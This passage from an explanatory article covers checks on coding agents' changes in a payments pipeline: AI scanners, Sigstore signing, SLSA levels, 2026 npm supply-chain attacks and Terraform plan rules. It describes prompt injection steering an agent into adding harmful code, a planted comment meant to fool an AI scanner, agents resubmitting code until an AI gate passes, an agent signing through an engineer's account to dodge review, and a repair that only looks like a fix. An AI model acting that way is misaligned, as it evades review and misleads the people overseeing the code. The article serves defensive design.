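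A company could close most of these gaps by scanning the exact commit again at the protected branch and recording the commit's digest with the result, as Koch proposes for all evidence. FORGE's feedback would still save time, because the agent would fix most problems before the commit reached that branch. FORGE also lets through any flaw that the scanners miss. Palumbo and colleagues present the coding case as a demonstration and give no figures for how many flaws FORGE stopped.

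### Scanners that use AI

AI models can find flaws that no one has written a rule for. The strongest recent evidence comes from the audits behind PHP's emergency fixes of 21 October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Calif found the first of two critical flaws in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using its own tool, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both flaws scored 9.2 and let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

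The flaws had been there for more than a decade, and experts had looked for problems during that time. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month professional audit in 2024 that included manual code review and tests of the running software. But budget limits narrowed the audit's scope, so it isn't a fair comparison between people and AI. Whittaker's account also suggests that part of Calif's achievement was making older bugs exploitable, in addition to finding new ones.

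Calif used generally available models without special tools, and said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than which model it used. It also cautioned that no model could yet find all bugs from simple prompts. In these audits, specialists studied one important program, whereas a scanner in a pipeline has to judge each change quickly and without an expert. The published accounts also don't include a count of the false alarms that the specialists had to discard. The PHP results are therefore a good reason to commission AI audits of important code, but weaker evidence for letting an AI scanner control a deployment gate.

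*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* cites evidence that AI judges' verdicts vary widely with the prompt and context. If an agent may resubmit the same code until it passes an AI scan, a flaw could get through by chance, so the gate should keep an earlier alarm active until someone resolves it. An attacker can also try to mislead an AI scanner, for instance with a comment in the caching package claiming that the security team has already approved the code.

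**Does a scanner share the author's blind spots?** A company might use the same model to write the payments query and to scan it. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence on how well that would work. After three agents had written code containing the target flaw, the researchers asked each one whether its code had any bugs. They counted an answer only if it identified the target flaw.

| Agent | Flawed results in which it identified the flaw |
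|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% |

So the models often knew enough to recognise a flaw but did not apply that knowledge while writing. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the problem in its closing message for about 12% of its flawed results, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. A separate review step is therefore worth having, even if the same model does the review.

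A quarter to a third of the flaws still got through. All the code under review was flawed, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same question would produce a false alarm on clean code. Firouzi and Ghafari's result with GPT-4o is less encouraging. After the model had criticised and improved its own code, 39% of the samples were still flawed.

Neither study had a different model review the same code, so neither shows that the blind spots are shared. A company can measure the overlap by giving both models old code with known flaws from its own history and counting the flaws that neither identifies. Until then, it is safer to use a different model for the scan, keep the rule-based scanners running, and let the AI scanner add alarms but not cancel them.

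### Flaws disclosed after deployment

A clean dependency or image scan shows only that the scanner found no match in its vulnerability databases that day. A company whose PHP image passed on 20 October had two critical disclosed flaws in production the next day, although it had changed nothing. Attackers may also exploit a flaw before the databases list it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted exploit four days before the fixes came out.

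Many operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that they had installed it. A gate can make that easier if it saves a list of the software in every artefact it lets through, with the artefact's digest and where it is running. The company can then compare the saved lists with vulnerability databases every day, without rebuilding or rescanning anything. PCI DSS sets intervals for certain scans, but a daily comparison would pick up a disclosure like this one much sooner.

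A patch may not fully fix a flaw. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws in November. One was left over from an incomplete October fix, so a company that had closed its October ticket had to reopen it.

Thresholds can block these repairs. If the payments service has two critical flaws and a fix exists for only one, a gate that forbids all critical flaws will reject the release that fixes it. The rule should compare the new version with the one in production and allow a release that makes the service safer, with an exception for any flaws that remain.

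### When the scanner itself is compromised

A scanner usually has access to all of a company's source code, and it often runs in a pipeline job that also holds passwords. An attacker who alters the scanner can steal the code and passwords, or make the scanner report every change as clean. In 2021, attackers exploited similar access by altering a script from Codecov, a service that measures how much of a company's code its tests run, and used it to collect credentials from customers' pipelines.

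The easiest defence is to run the scanner in a separate job, with read-only access to the code, no deployment credentials and no network connections except to its vulnerability database. A company can also pin the scanner by digest, so that a changed file will not run under an old version number. A scanner that never updates will lack new rules, but many scanners keep the vulnerability data separate from the program, so the data can update daily while a person approves each new version of the program.

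False clean results are harder to notice. The pipeline can regularly scan a small sample program with a known flaw and raise an alert if the scanner misses the flaw. This would catch a broken scanner or a crude attack. A more careful attacker would let the scanner report the sample correctly and hide only the flaw they planned to use. The best chance of noticing this is a second scanner from a different supplier that covers the same kind of flaw.

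## What does a signature on an artefact prove?

Pinning a scanner or any other artefact by its digest keeps an altered copy from running, but the company first has to learn the right digest from someone it trusts. A digital signature shows that whoever held a particular key signed a particular digest, so anyone can detect a later change to the file. It doesn't show how the file was made or whether it is safe to run. Pipelines therefore add other signed statements, but several times in 2026 attackers published harmful packages that carried these statements too.

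### Signing a digest

SHA-256, the usual way to compute a digest, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one byte of the file gives an unrelated digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

To sign a file, a person or program needs two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the file's digest and combines it with the private key to make the signature. The verifier recomputes the digest from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that digest.

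This example shows how signing works in RSA, a long-established method, using numbers far too small to be secure. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the digest is 4.

1. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
2. The verifier raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the digest.
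3. If someone alters the file and its digest becomes 5, the same calculation still gives 4, and the check fails.

To forge a signature for the altered file, an attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Anyone could find that number, 14, by trial and error. Real keys use a number of more than 600 digits in place of 33, and no known method would find the answer in a useful time on an ordinary computer.

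The mathematical check on a signature doesn't identify the key's owner. Sigstore, an open-source signing project whose contributors include Google, Red Hat and GitHub, lists this among the weaknesses of traditional signing, along with the difficulty of keeping the private key safe and replacing it if it is stolen. Storing a signing key in a pipeline also gives an agent another secret to find, just as the agent at PocketOS found a hosting token.

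### Short-lived keys and a public log

Sigstore avoids the stored key. When a pipeline job signs an artefact, Sigstore works as follows:

1. The job creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority with an identity token, the same kind of token that lets a GitHub job log in to a cloud provider without a password.
3. The authority checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate, which ties the public key to an identity. For a pipeline job, that identity is a workflow in a repository. For a person, it is usually an email address.
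4. The job signs the artefact and discards the private key.
5. The digest, signature and certificate go into a public log with a timestamp. Nobody can change or remove an entry later without detection.

The certificate will usually have expired by the time anyone verifies the artefact, so the verifier uses the log's timestamp to confirm that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate, the log entry and whether the signer's identity is the one it expected. The identity check is easy to leave out, but without it, an artefact that an attacker signed under their own name would pass.

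A company can also use the log to discover signatures it did not make, but only if it checks the entries. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that someone who steals an identity can obtain a genuine certificate, and that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services could go unnoticed if no outsiders monitor the logs. For private software, public entries can reveal the names of a company's repositories and workflows. A payments company could run its own Sigstore services instead, but it would lose outside monitoring of the log.

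### Attestations and bills of materials

A signature on a bare digest doesn't show how the artefact was made. In-toto, an open-source framework for claims about how software is produced, provides a standard format for adding that information. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a subject (one or more artefacts, with their digests), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and usually a predicate (the claim itself). For the payments image, the predicate might be provenance that lists the repository, commit and build workflow. Another statement about the same image might contain a test result. The signature covers the whole statement, so moving a good test result onto a different image would invalidate the signature.

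Verifiers match a statement's subject to an artefact by digest alone and can ignore the subject's name. If the statement lists several digests made with different hash algorithms, one match is enough. A company should therefore accept only strong algorithms, because an attacker may be able to make two files that share a digest under an old, weak one.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in an artefact with their versions. It can be the predicate of an in-toto statement, and SLSA's *Software attestations* gives SPDX, a common SBOM format, as one option. If someone disclosed a flaw in PHP or the caching package, a company would search the SBOM for the affected component. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and SLSA's own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label believable. An accurate SBOM can still list an unsafe component. An SBOM can also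 miss one, because a tool that copies the list from the project's declared dependencies won't detect that someone has swapped a package's files on the build machine.

### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA grades how far a verifier can rely on such statements. Its Build track covers the step from source to artefact, and its Source track, added in version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), covers how the source was written and reviewed. The requirements below come from SLSA's page on the Build track and its *Source* requirements.

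| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned and is trivial to forge | The source is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | The code host preserves the branch's history and records who changed it, when and under which controls |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | The code host continuously enforces the organisation's rules on protected branches |
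| 4 | (none) | Two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch |

The difference between Build Levels 2 and 3 matters most in the attacks described below. At Level 2, code that runs during the build may be able to access the identity used to sign the result. Even Level 3 relies on a trustworthy build platform and doesn't cover a malicious insider there.

SLSA's advice on verification for the Build track also assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository. This assumption fits coding agents badly because they routinely write to the repository. If a prompt injection leads an agent to add harmful code and the change gets merged, even perfect build provenance will only trace the artefact back to that code. To guard against this, a company also needs evidence about the source.

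The Source track creates a different problem for agents, because a team that follows the rule literally would have an incentive to hide them behind people's accounts. The track defines a trusted person as "a human" whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires two trusted people for each change, and the uploader can be one of them. An agent that uploads under its own identity doesn't count, so its change needs two human reviewers. If the same agent uses an engineer's account, the record shows a human uploader and the change appears to need only one reviewer.

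SLSA lets an organisation allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two-party review. Its examples are migration bots and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and code that no single person can influence alone. A general coding agent seems not to meet the intent of this requirement, because anyone who writes its instructions, or a web page it reads, can change what it does without touching its code.

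### The payments image from build to admission

Suppose the payments change has merged, and the company runs its containers on Kubernetes with an admission check that verifies provenance. The database rename is applied separately, so the image contains only the new query and the caching package from this change.

A hosted build platform fetches the merged commit, builds the image and computes its digest. It writes a provenance statement listing that digest, the repository, the commit and the workflow, then signs it through Sigstore. The image and the statement go to the company's registry, a store for finished images. The pipeline then sends the cluster a request to run the image, identifying it by digest because someone could point a label such as "latest" at another image after the check.

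The admission check compares the image and its statement with values the company set in advance. These values need the same protection as the gate's other rules, because an agent that could edit them could approve its own build machine.

Two other images fail. In one, somebody has changed one byte of the image in the registry and left the original statement attached. In the other, an engineer's agent has built the same commit on a laptop to avoid a slow pipeline, then signed the image through Sigstore as the engineer.

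| Check | Approved build | One byte changed | Laptop build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image's digest matches the statement | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The signature fits the statement | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The log entry falls within the certificate's life | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The signer is the approved build workflow | Pass | Pass | Fail: the signer is an engineer's email address |
| The source is the payments repository | Pass | Pass | Rests on the laptop's word |
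| Result | Runs | Rejected | Rejected |

If an attacker changed a byte of the artefact and updated the digest in the signed statement to match, the signature would no longer be valid. The attacker could sign a new statement with their own key, but verification would still fail because the signer is not the expected one.

The laptop image may contain exactly the right code, but the gate rejects it because nobody can tell. The laptop might have had an altered compiler or an old copy of a package. A check for "any valid signature" would have accepted the image. An agent could cause a subtler version of the problem by editing the approved workflow to run on a machine of its choosing. GitHub's provenance for the packages in the TanStack attack (below) recorded that they were built on GitHub-hosted machines, so a verifier can require that value too.

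SLSA recommends rejecting any build parameter that the verifier doesn't recognise. Otherwise an unapproved build option could change what the software does even when the repository and workflow are as expected.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

After the approved image passes, an engineer might say that it is "verified". That word can cover four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | How the image could still do harm |
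|---|---|---|
| The image is unaltered | A signature on its digest | It was harmful when the platform signed it |
| It came from this build | Signed provenance | The build used a bad package |
| People reviewed this source | A source attestation tied to the commit | The reviewers approved without reading |
| It is safe | No signature can establish this; tests, scans and review reduce the doubt | All of them missed the fault |

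The image can satisfy the first three claims even if the agent's query lets one shop see another's totals. SLSA lists code quality among what it does not cover. It also treats an artefact's level as independent of the levels of its dependencies. The payments image could therefore reach Build Level 3 while containing a caching package that someone built on a laptop, unless the company verifies its packages separately before the build.

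### Harmful packages with valid provenance

The clearest recent cases come from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. With npm's trusted publishing, a project names one of its pipeline workflows, and npm accepts new versions from that workflow when it authenticates with an identity token. The project therefore doesn't need to store a password, and each release gets provenance.

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of web development tools. All had valid provenance. SLSA (2026) and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describe the route:

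1. The day before, the attacker opened a change request from a copy of the repository. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' requests with the main repository's permissions, so the attacker's code ran there without a merge.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that workflows share to save time.
3. Maintainers merged some unrelated changes. The release workflow started, restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's code during its tests.
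4. The code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm, skipping the workflow's own publishing step.

The provenance named the right repository, workflow and branch, and it was accurate because the attacker's code had run in TanStack's pipeline. The packages stole cloud, GitHub and other credentials from machines that installed them, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages from several organisations. It also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, but an outside investigation found no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

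Some reports said the packages had Build Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack because it must stop one build from poisoning another's cache. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument holds up, since the attack depended on that kind of sharing between builds. The unsafe workflow that let the attacker in is outside SLSA's scope, and could have exposed other credentials even on a Level 3 platform.

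Three weeks later, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's packages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attackers avoided code review by pushing "orphan" commits, which have no link to the repository's earlier history. They then triggered workflows that published the packages with valid provenance. In August, ten harmful versions of another package also had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

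In September the target was a package for connecting agents to outside tools through MCP. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026), which draws on a report by the security firm CloudSEK, describes how someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The intruder changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start a release, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish without human involvement. The harmful version was the latest on npm for about 36 minutes. Its provenance record, still in Sigstore's public log, lists the intruder's commit. CloudSEK pointed out that provenance can show where a build happened but not whether its source code can be trusted. The firm found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against any organisation.

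Provenance checks stop some attacks. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* contrasts the TanStack attack with one on Axios, another JavaScript package. The Axios attacker published the harmful versions by hand with a stolen token, so they lacked the provenance that genuine versions normally had. A company that required provenance for every version would have rejected the harmful ones.

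### What the verifier could still have checked

Checking the expected repository and workflow did not help in the TanStack case, because both were correct. However, the workflow runs that published the packages had ended in failure. The malware had broken the tests, and the attacker used a stolen token to publish the packages anyway. SLSA notes that standard verification tools don't check a run's outcome. The payments company could require its own build run to have succeeded before the image deploys. It should also keep the permission to publish out of the job that runs the tests, so that a failed test can prevent a release. A more careful attacker would leave the tests working, and TanStack acknowledged that its attack might then have gone unnoticed for far longer.

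An independent rebuild would be harder to evade. A second party builds the same commit on separate machines and compares the digests. Code from a poisoned cache would be missing from the second build, so the digests would differ. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same bytes. Many builds aren't, often because they write the current time into a file.

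For the other attacks, a check on the source would have done more.

| Attack | What was accurate | Check that would probably have failed |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | Repository, workflow and branch | Successful run; match with an independent rebuild; Build Level 3 |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | The pipeline that built the packages | A reviewed commit on a protected branch |
| MCP package, September 2026 | The intruder's commit and the workflow | Review by a second person; an alert on changes to the release workflow |

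A company can require source attestations for its own code more easily than for other people's packages. The Source track is only a year old, and many small projects have one maintainer, so they lack the second reviewer that Source Level 4 requires. A company that required Level 4 from every dependency might have few packages it could install. SLSA suggests a summary attestation as a partial solution, in which a trusted verifier checks the underlying evidence once and signs the result for everyone else. The company would then depend on that verifier's judgement.

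A vulnerability scan would not have flagged the package in September either, because the main databases still had no advisory about it 11 days after the attack.

Waiting to install new versions would have helped, because outsiders noticed the TanStack packages within about 20 minutes and the harmful MCP package was the latest version for little more than half an hour. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that Dependabot now waits three days before proposing a new version. That doesn't cover an agent that picks a package itself, so the payments pipeline would need its own minimum age for new versions, with an exception for urgent security fixes. A delay works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime.

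GitHub, which owns npm, made several other changes between March and July 2026. Workflows that outsiders can trigger can now read the shared cache but not write to it, which blocks the method used to attack TanStack. Version 12 of npm's installation tool no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default. That would have blocked the TanStack malware but not the September attack, in which the harmful code ran when someone started the program. Projects can also choose staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. An intruder in the pipeline would then also need the maintainer's login.

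Some developers want authors to sign their own packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. InfoQ quotes one reply, that a compromised build system will "merrily sign the compromised packages as well". This objection is weaker when maintainers sign on their own machines, but a maintainer who signs whatever the pipeline produced would still sign the malware. In the September case, CloudSEK suspects the intruder got in through a developer's infected machine, which might also have exposed a signing key.

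Verifiers also have to identify the repository correctly. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, October 2026) reports a flaw involving "slugs", the readable names in web addresses. A slug can pass to a new owner after a project renames or deletes its repository, so checking the code host's permanent identification number is safer than checking the name.

### Whose key signs an agent's commit?

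Evidence about source code depends on knowing who wrote it. Git doesn't check the author's name on a commit, so anyone can type "Copilot" or a colleague's name. A signature is harder to fake, and it covers the commit's digest, and therefore every file in that snapshot and the history behind it. GitHub compares the signature with the keys registered to an account and shows a "Verified" label if they match.

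Copilot cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before then it could not work in repositories that required signatures, so a team that wanted the agent had to drop the requirement for everyone. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes the co-author credit and session log link in Copilot's commits, but both are ordinary text that anyone could copy into an unsigned commit. A reviewer should rely on them only if the commit has Copilot's valid signature.

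An agent on an engineer's laptop usually runs the same Git program with the same settings, so if Git signs automatically, it signs the agent's commits with the engineer's key. GitHub then shows the engineer's name and "Verified". The signature is valid, but it only proves that someone or something used the key, not that the engineer wrote the code, read it or knew about it. Some tools add a line naming the agent as co-author, but the user or the agent can leave it out.

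A shared key also makes a mistake hard to undo. If the agent misbehaves, revoking its access to the key also revokes the engineer's, and nobody can use the signatures to tell the agent's past commits from the engineer's. GitHub's "Verified" labels don't help, because GitHub has stored the result of each check permanently since the change announced in *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024). Good commits therefore keep their label when an engineer changes keys, but the label only shows that the signature passed on the day GitHub checked it.

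It is better to give the agent its own account and signing identity, and to keep the engineer's key on a hardware device that signs only when someone touches it. Touches have to be rare, because an engineer who taps the device 40 times a day to keep an agent working will stop looking at what each tap signs.

Merging can replace these signatures. Many teams "squash" a branch, which combines its commits into one new commit. When someone does this on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the new commit with its own key. The commit on the main branch then has GitHub's signature, and the agent's signature remains only on the original commits. A company that wants to know which production code came from agents should record the author when it merges the code.

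A signature on the agent's commit also covers the infrastructure file with the renamed database, which the signature on the payments image does not. It would show that the file is exactly what the agent wrote, but you couldn't tell from it whether applying the file renames the database or deletes it. That depends on the infrastructure tool and on what already exists in production, and neither is part of the commit.

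## How can an infrastructure change be checked before it is applied?

The team can find out what the rename will do by computing a plan, which accounts for what the company already runs. The details below come from Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool made by HashiCorp.

### Desired state, recorded state and plan

The desired state is what the infrastructure files describe. For the payments service, they might describe one database of a certain size, on a private network, with nightly backups. The recorded state is a separate file where Terraform tracks what it has created. HashiCorp's *State* explains that this file's main purpose is to link each entry in the infrastructure files to a real object, so the entry labelled `payments` points to a specific database at the cloud provider.

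To compute a plan, Terraform first updates its record to match the real objects, then works out which steps would make the infrastructure match the configuration files. The printed plan marks each step with a symbol. According to the training site KodeKloud, `+` means create, `~` means change in place, `-` means destroy and `-/+` means replace. A final line counts the additions, changes and deletions.

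The record also needs protection. By default, Terraform stores it on the disk of the machine where it runs. If the file is lost, Terraform has no link to the existing database and will plan to create another. HashiCorp recommends a shared remote store and warns against keeping the record in version control without proper locking and access control, because it can contain secrets. If an agent deletes the database's entry from the record to get past an error, the link is also lost, although the database keeps running.

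### Why a rename can delete the database

Terraform identifies a resource by its address, which combines the resource's type with its label in the file. HashiCorp explains that Terraform uses this address to match its record to the files. In the payments change, the agent edits the label from `payments` to `payments_main`. This changes the address, so Terraform plans to destroy the existing database and create an empty one. Moving a resource into a module (a reusable group of resources) has the same effect, and HashiCorp's *Migrating Resources into a Module in Terraform* warns that this can cause downtime or data loss.

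The agent can prevent this by declaring the move in the same change. In the format given by HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*, the declaration would be:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.payments
  to   = aws_db_instance.payments_main
}
```

Terraform then attaches the existing database to the new address, and the plan contains no deletion. The block has to stay in the file until every environment has applied it. If an agent removes the block after staging has applied it but before production has, production's next plan will include deleting the database.

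A declared move covers only a change of address. Cloud providers don't allow some settings to be changed on an existing database, so Terraform replaces the whole database instead. This isn't always obvious from the edited line, but the plan will show the replacement.

Terraform also has a setting called `prevent_destroy`, which makes it reject plans to destroy a resource, but the setting does not protect an existing database when its entry is renamed. The setting is part of the resource's entry in the file, and Terraform does not copy it into the record. HashiCorp states that if someone removes the entry, Terraform will destroy the resource even if the setting was on. A rename removes the old entry, so the setting protects only the new, empty database.

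Protection at the cloud provider works better. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply* advises that the only sure method is a policy in an external system, and that many services offer such an option for individual resources. Once the option is on, the provider will not delete the database until someone turns the option off, which the agent should not have permission to do.

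| Change to the payments database | What the plan lists | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| New label only | Destroy the old database, create a new one | Lost |
| New label and a `moved` block | A move, with no deletion | Kept |
| New label, with `prevent_destroy` in the entry | Destroy the old database, create a new one | Lost |
| New label, with deletion protection at the provider | Destroy the old database, create a new one | Kept, because the provider refuses the deletion |
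| New value for a setting that can't change on a live database | Replace the database | Lost, unless the provider refuses the deletion |

The payments service may fail even if the provider refuses the deletion, because Terraform does not undo the steps it completed before an error. By then it may already have created the empty database and connected the service to it.

### Applying the plan that passed the checks

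Suppose a reviewer approves a plan at 10:00 that only increases the database's size. Someone merges the rename at 10:20, and the pipeline runs Terraform's `apply` command on the latest files at 10:30. By default, according to HashiCorp, this command generates a new plan and asks the user to approve it. Nobody can answer in an automated pipeline, so teams often add an option that skips the question. Terraform then carries out the new plan, including the deletion, even though the reviewer approved only the size increase.

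The pipeline can avoid this by saving the plan to a file, checking that file and passing the same file to `apply`. HashiCorp says that Terraform will then perform only the changes listed in the plan. Terraform runs a saved plan without asking for confirmation, so every check has to come first, and anyone who can swap the file can change production. The pipeline should record the file's digest when the plan passes and confirm that it still matches just before applying. It should also store the file where the agent can neither read nor write it, since the file includes a copy of the recorded state and any secrets that state contains.

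A saved plan can go out of date. Terraform rejects it if another run has since updated the record. But if an engineer changes something by hand at the cloud provider, the record stays the same and Terraform may apply the outdated plan. Applying a plan soon after checking it reduces this risk.

Computing a plan also carries some risk. Terraform does not change resources at this stage, but it runs plug-ins, and sometimes scripts, that the configuration files specify. An agent that can edit those files can therefore run code in the planning job, so that job should have read-only credentials. The wipe in the Supabase case happened at the equivalent stage.

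### A policy rule for plans

Terraform can export a saved plan as structured data, which a policy engine can then check. The following rule, written in Open Policy Agent's language, blocks any plan that deletes an Amazon database or storage bucket:

```
deny contains message if {
    some item in input.resource_changes
    item.type in {"aws_db_instance", "aws_s3_bucket"}
    "delete" in item.change.actions
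    message := sprintf("This plan deletes %s", [item.address])
}
```

The engine denies the plan if the planned actions for any resource of the two listed types include a deletion, and it names the resource. Replacements count as well, because the exported plan records each one as a deletion and a creation. The undeclared rename fails this rule and the rename with a `moved` block passes.

The check protects only the resource types on its list. Amazon has several other services that store data, and an agent could later create a table in one of them. It is safer to block all deletions except those of types the team knows hold no data, such as firewall rules.

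Sometimes a team wants Terraform to stop managing a database without deleting it. The forum thread *Prevent_destroy should be able to be silent. Terraform modules need persistent resources* describes a `removed` block, introduced in Terraform 1.7, that removes an object from Terraform's record and leaves it running. The rule allows this because the plan contains no deletion. To delete an old database, the company needs a named person to grant an exception for that one resource address.

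### What a plan leaves out

Some values don't exist until Terraform applies the plan, so the plan lists them as "known after apply". Suppose a rule blocks any storage bucket whose access policy admits everyone. If the agent writes a policy that includes the identifier of a network the same plan will create, the plan may list the whole policy as unknown. The rule then finds no forbidden text and does not block the plan. For settings that matter to security, the rule should refer unknown values to a person, and the pipeline should check the real values after the change.

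A plan covers only what Terraform manages. A second payments database that an engineer created by hand is in neither the files nor the record, so no plan will include it. Terraform does detect manual changes to resources in its record, but it usually plans to reverse them, which could undo an emergency fix such as a firewall rule that blocks an attacker. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* says that Terraform by default fetches the latest details of every resource for each plan. Teams with very large systems sometimes turn this off to save time, and their plans may then miss manual changes.

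Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a reporting job already has permission to create small programs in the company's cloud account, and an agent's change lets it assign existing roles to those programs. A rule that checks for new database permissions would pass the change, because it grants none. But the job can now create a program, give it the payments administrator's role and read every payment. To catch this, a tool has to analyse all the permissions in the account, including those the plan doesn't change.

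### Why two scanners disagree about the same files

A scan of the infrastructure files looks for insecure settings, such as a storage bucket that anyone can read. It can run before a plan exists because it needs neither the record nor access to the cloud. For the August benchmark *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) ran two such scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on files that seven models had written.

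Each model received 17 tasks involving Amazon storage, encryption keys and networks. The researchers used six versions of each prompt and ran each version five times, which gave 510 files per model. They scanned only the files that Terraform accepted as valid. The table shows results for four of the models when the prompts spelled out the scanners' rules. A file passed only if it failed no checks.

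| Model | Valid files | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 134 | 31 (23.1%) | 124 (92.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 2 (1.9%) | 84 (79.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 2 (1.4%) | 24 (16.4%) |
| WizardCoder 33B | 121 | 0 | 1 (0.8%) |

The study calls one model Claude Opus 4, but its settings list version 4.5. Newer models have superseded all seven models, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents write. The disagreement between the scanners is still informative because teams still use both.

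Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. They ignored Trivy's low-severity findings but counted every Checkov failure, however minor. The most common Checkov failures were storage buckets that sent no notifications about events (583) and buckets with no copy in another region (534). A lack of notifications does not open a bucket to attackers, though a company may have good reasons to want both features.

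The all-or-nothing scoring widens the gap further. If a file has a 93% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks, it has only about a 23% chance of passing all 20. A scanner with more rules will therefore fail many more files, even if few files fail any given rule.

Every file that passed Checkov also passed Trivy, so Checkov was the stricter of the two in this test. A gate that required a clean Checkov report would have blocked 103 of Claude's 134 files, some of them probably over features the company did not need. If the team doesn't choose which rules can block a change, the scan will cause the same fatigue as false alarms in code scans.

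The prompt also mattered a lot. When it did not mention security, none of Claude's files passed Checkov and only 4 passed Trivy. A company can give its agents the rules in advance, but it still has to scan the result, because even the very specific prompts left most files with at least one Checkov failure.

### Do people write safer infrastructure files?

The benchmark had no human-written files for comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 AI-written files and 634 human-written ones. Small files tend to have more findings per resource than large ones, so Shaw compared files with similar numbers of resources. Files from the 12 model configurations had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human-written files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and 1.4 for files with 20 or more, where the difference could be due to chance.

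The prompts explain some of this. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so a model could produce a finding just by following the prompt. With those prompts excluded, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times as many findings per resource as the human files. But the human files were written for different tasks, and many were curated examples rather than production infrastructure.

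The resource counts are also flawed because, as Shaw acknowledges, the counting program missed resources in the AI-written files for two of the four formats. This inflates the findings per resource for those files. The program worked best on Terraform files, where the models averaged 4.60 findings per resource and people averaged 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. That ratio does not adjust for file size. The AI-written Terraform files were much larger, so a comparison that adjusted for size might show a wider gap, but Shaw does not report that comparison. The models probably wrote less secure files than people, but the factor of three or four is doubtful.

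### Repairs that change the wrong setting

An agent can also respond to a finding with an edit that doesn't fix it. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) gives an example in which Checkov reported that a server's disk was unencrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a valid file that turned off the server's public internet address but left the disk unencrypted. A busy reviewer might well have accepted this edit because it looks like a security improvement. Checkov reported the same finding again, and the model corrected the encryption setting on its second attempt.

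Chauhan gave three models 50 faulty Terraform files each. With a single attempt, 32% to 50% of the repairs removed the target finding without adding a new one. When the models could see results from the scanner, Checkov, and retry up to twice, 68% to 92% did. These results apply to the model versions tested in April 2026. The files came from Checkov's own test suite, and the study used only Checkov to assess the repairs. Some files contained several faulty resources, so a model could repair the intended one and still fail. One of the two single-attempt prompts did not identify the fault, but the one that did produced slightly worse results.

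A repair can pass the scanner and still be dangerous to apply. Customers can encrypt a database in Amazon's managed service only when they create it. If an agent adds the encryption setting to the existing payments database, the file will pass Checkov, but Terraform will plan to replace the database with an empty one. Chauhan's checks do not include a Terraform plan. A pipeline therefore needs to scan the repaired file and then apply its deletion rule to the resulting plan.

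### Agents' infrastructure changes in real projects

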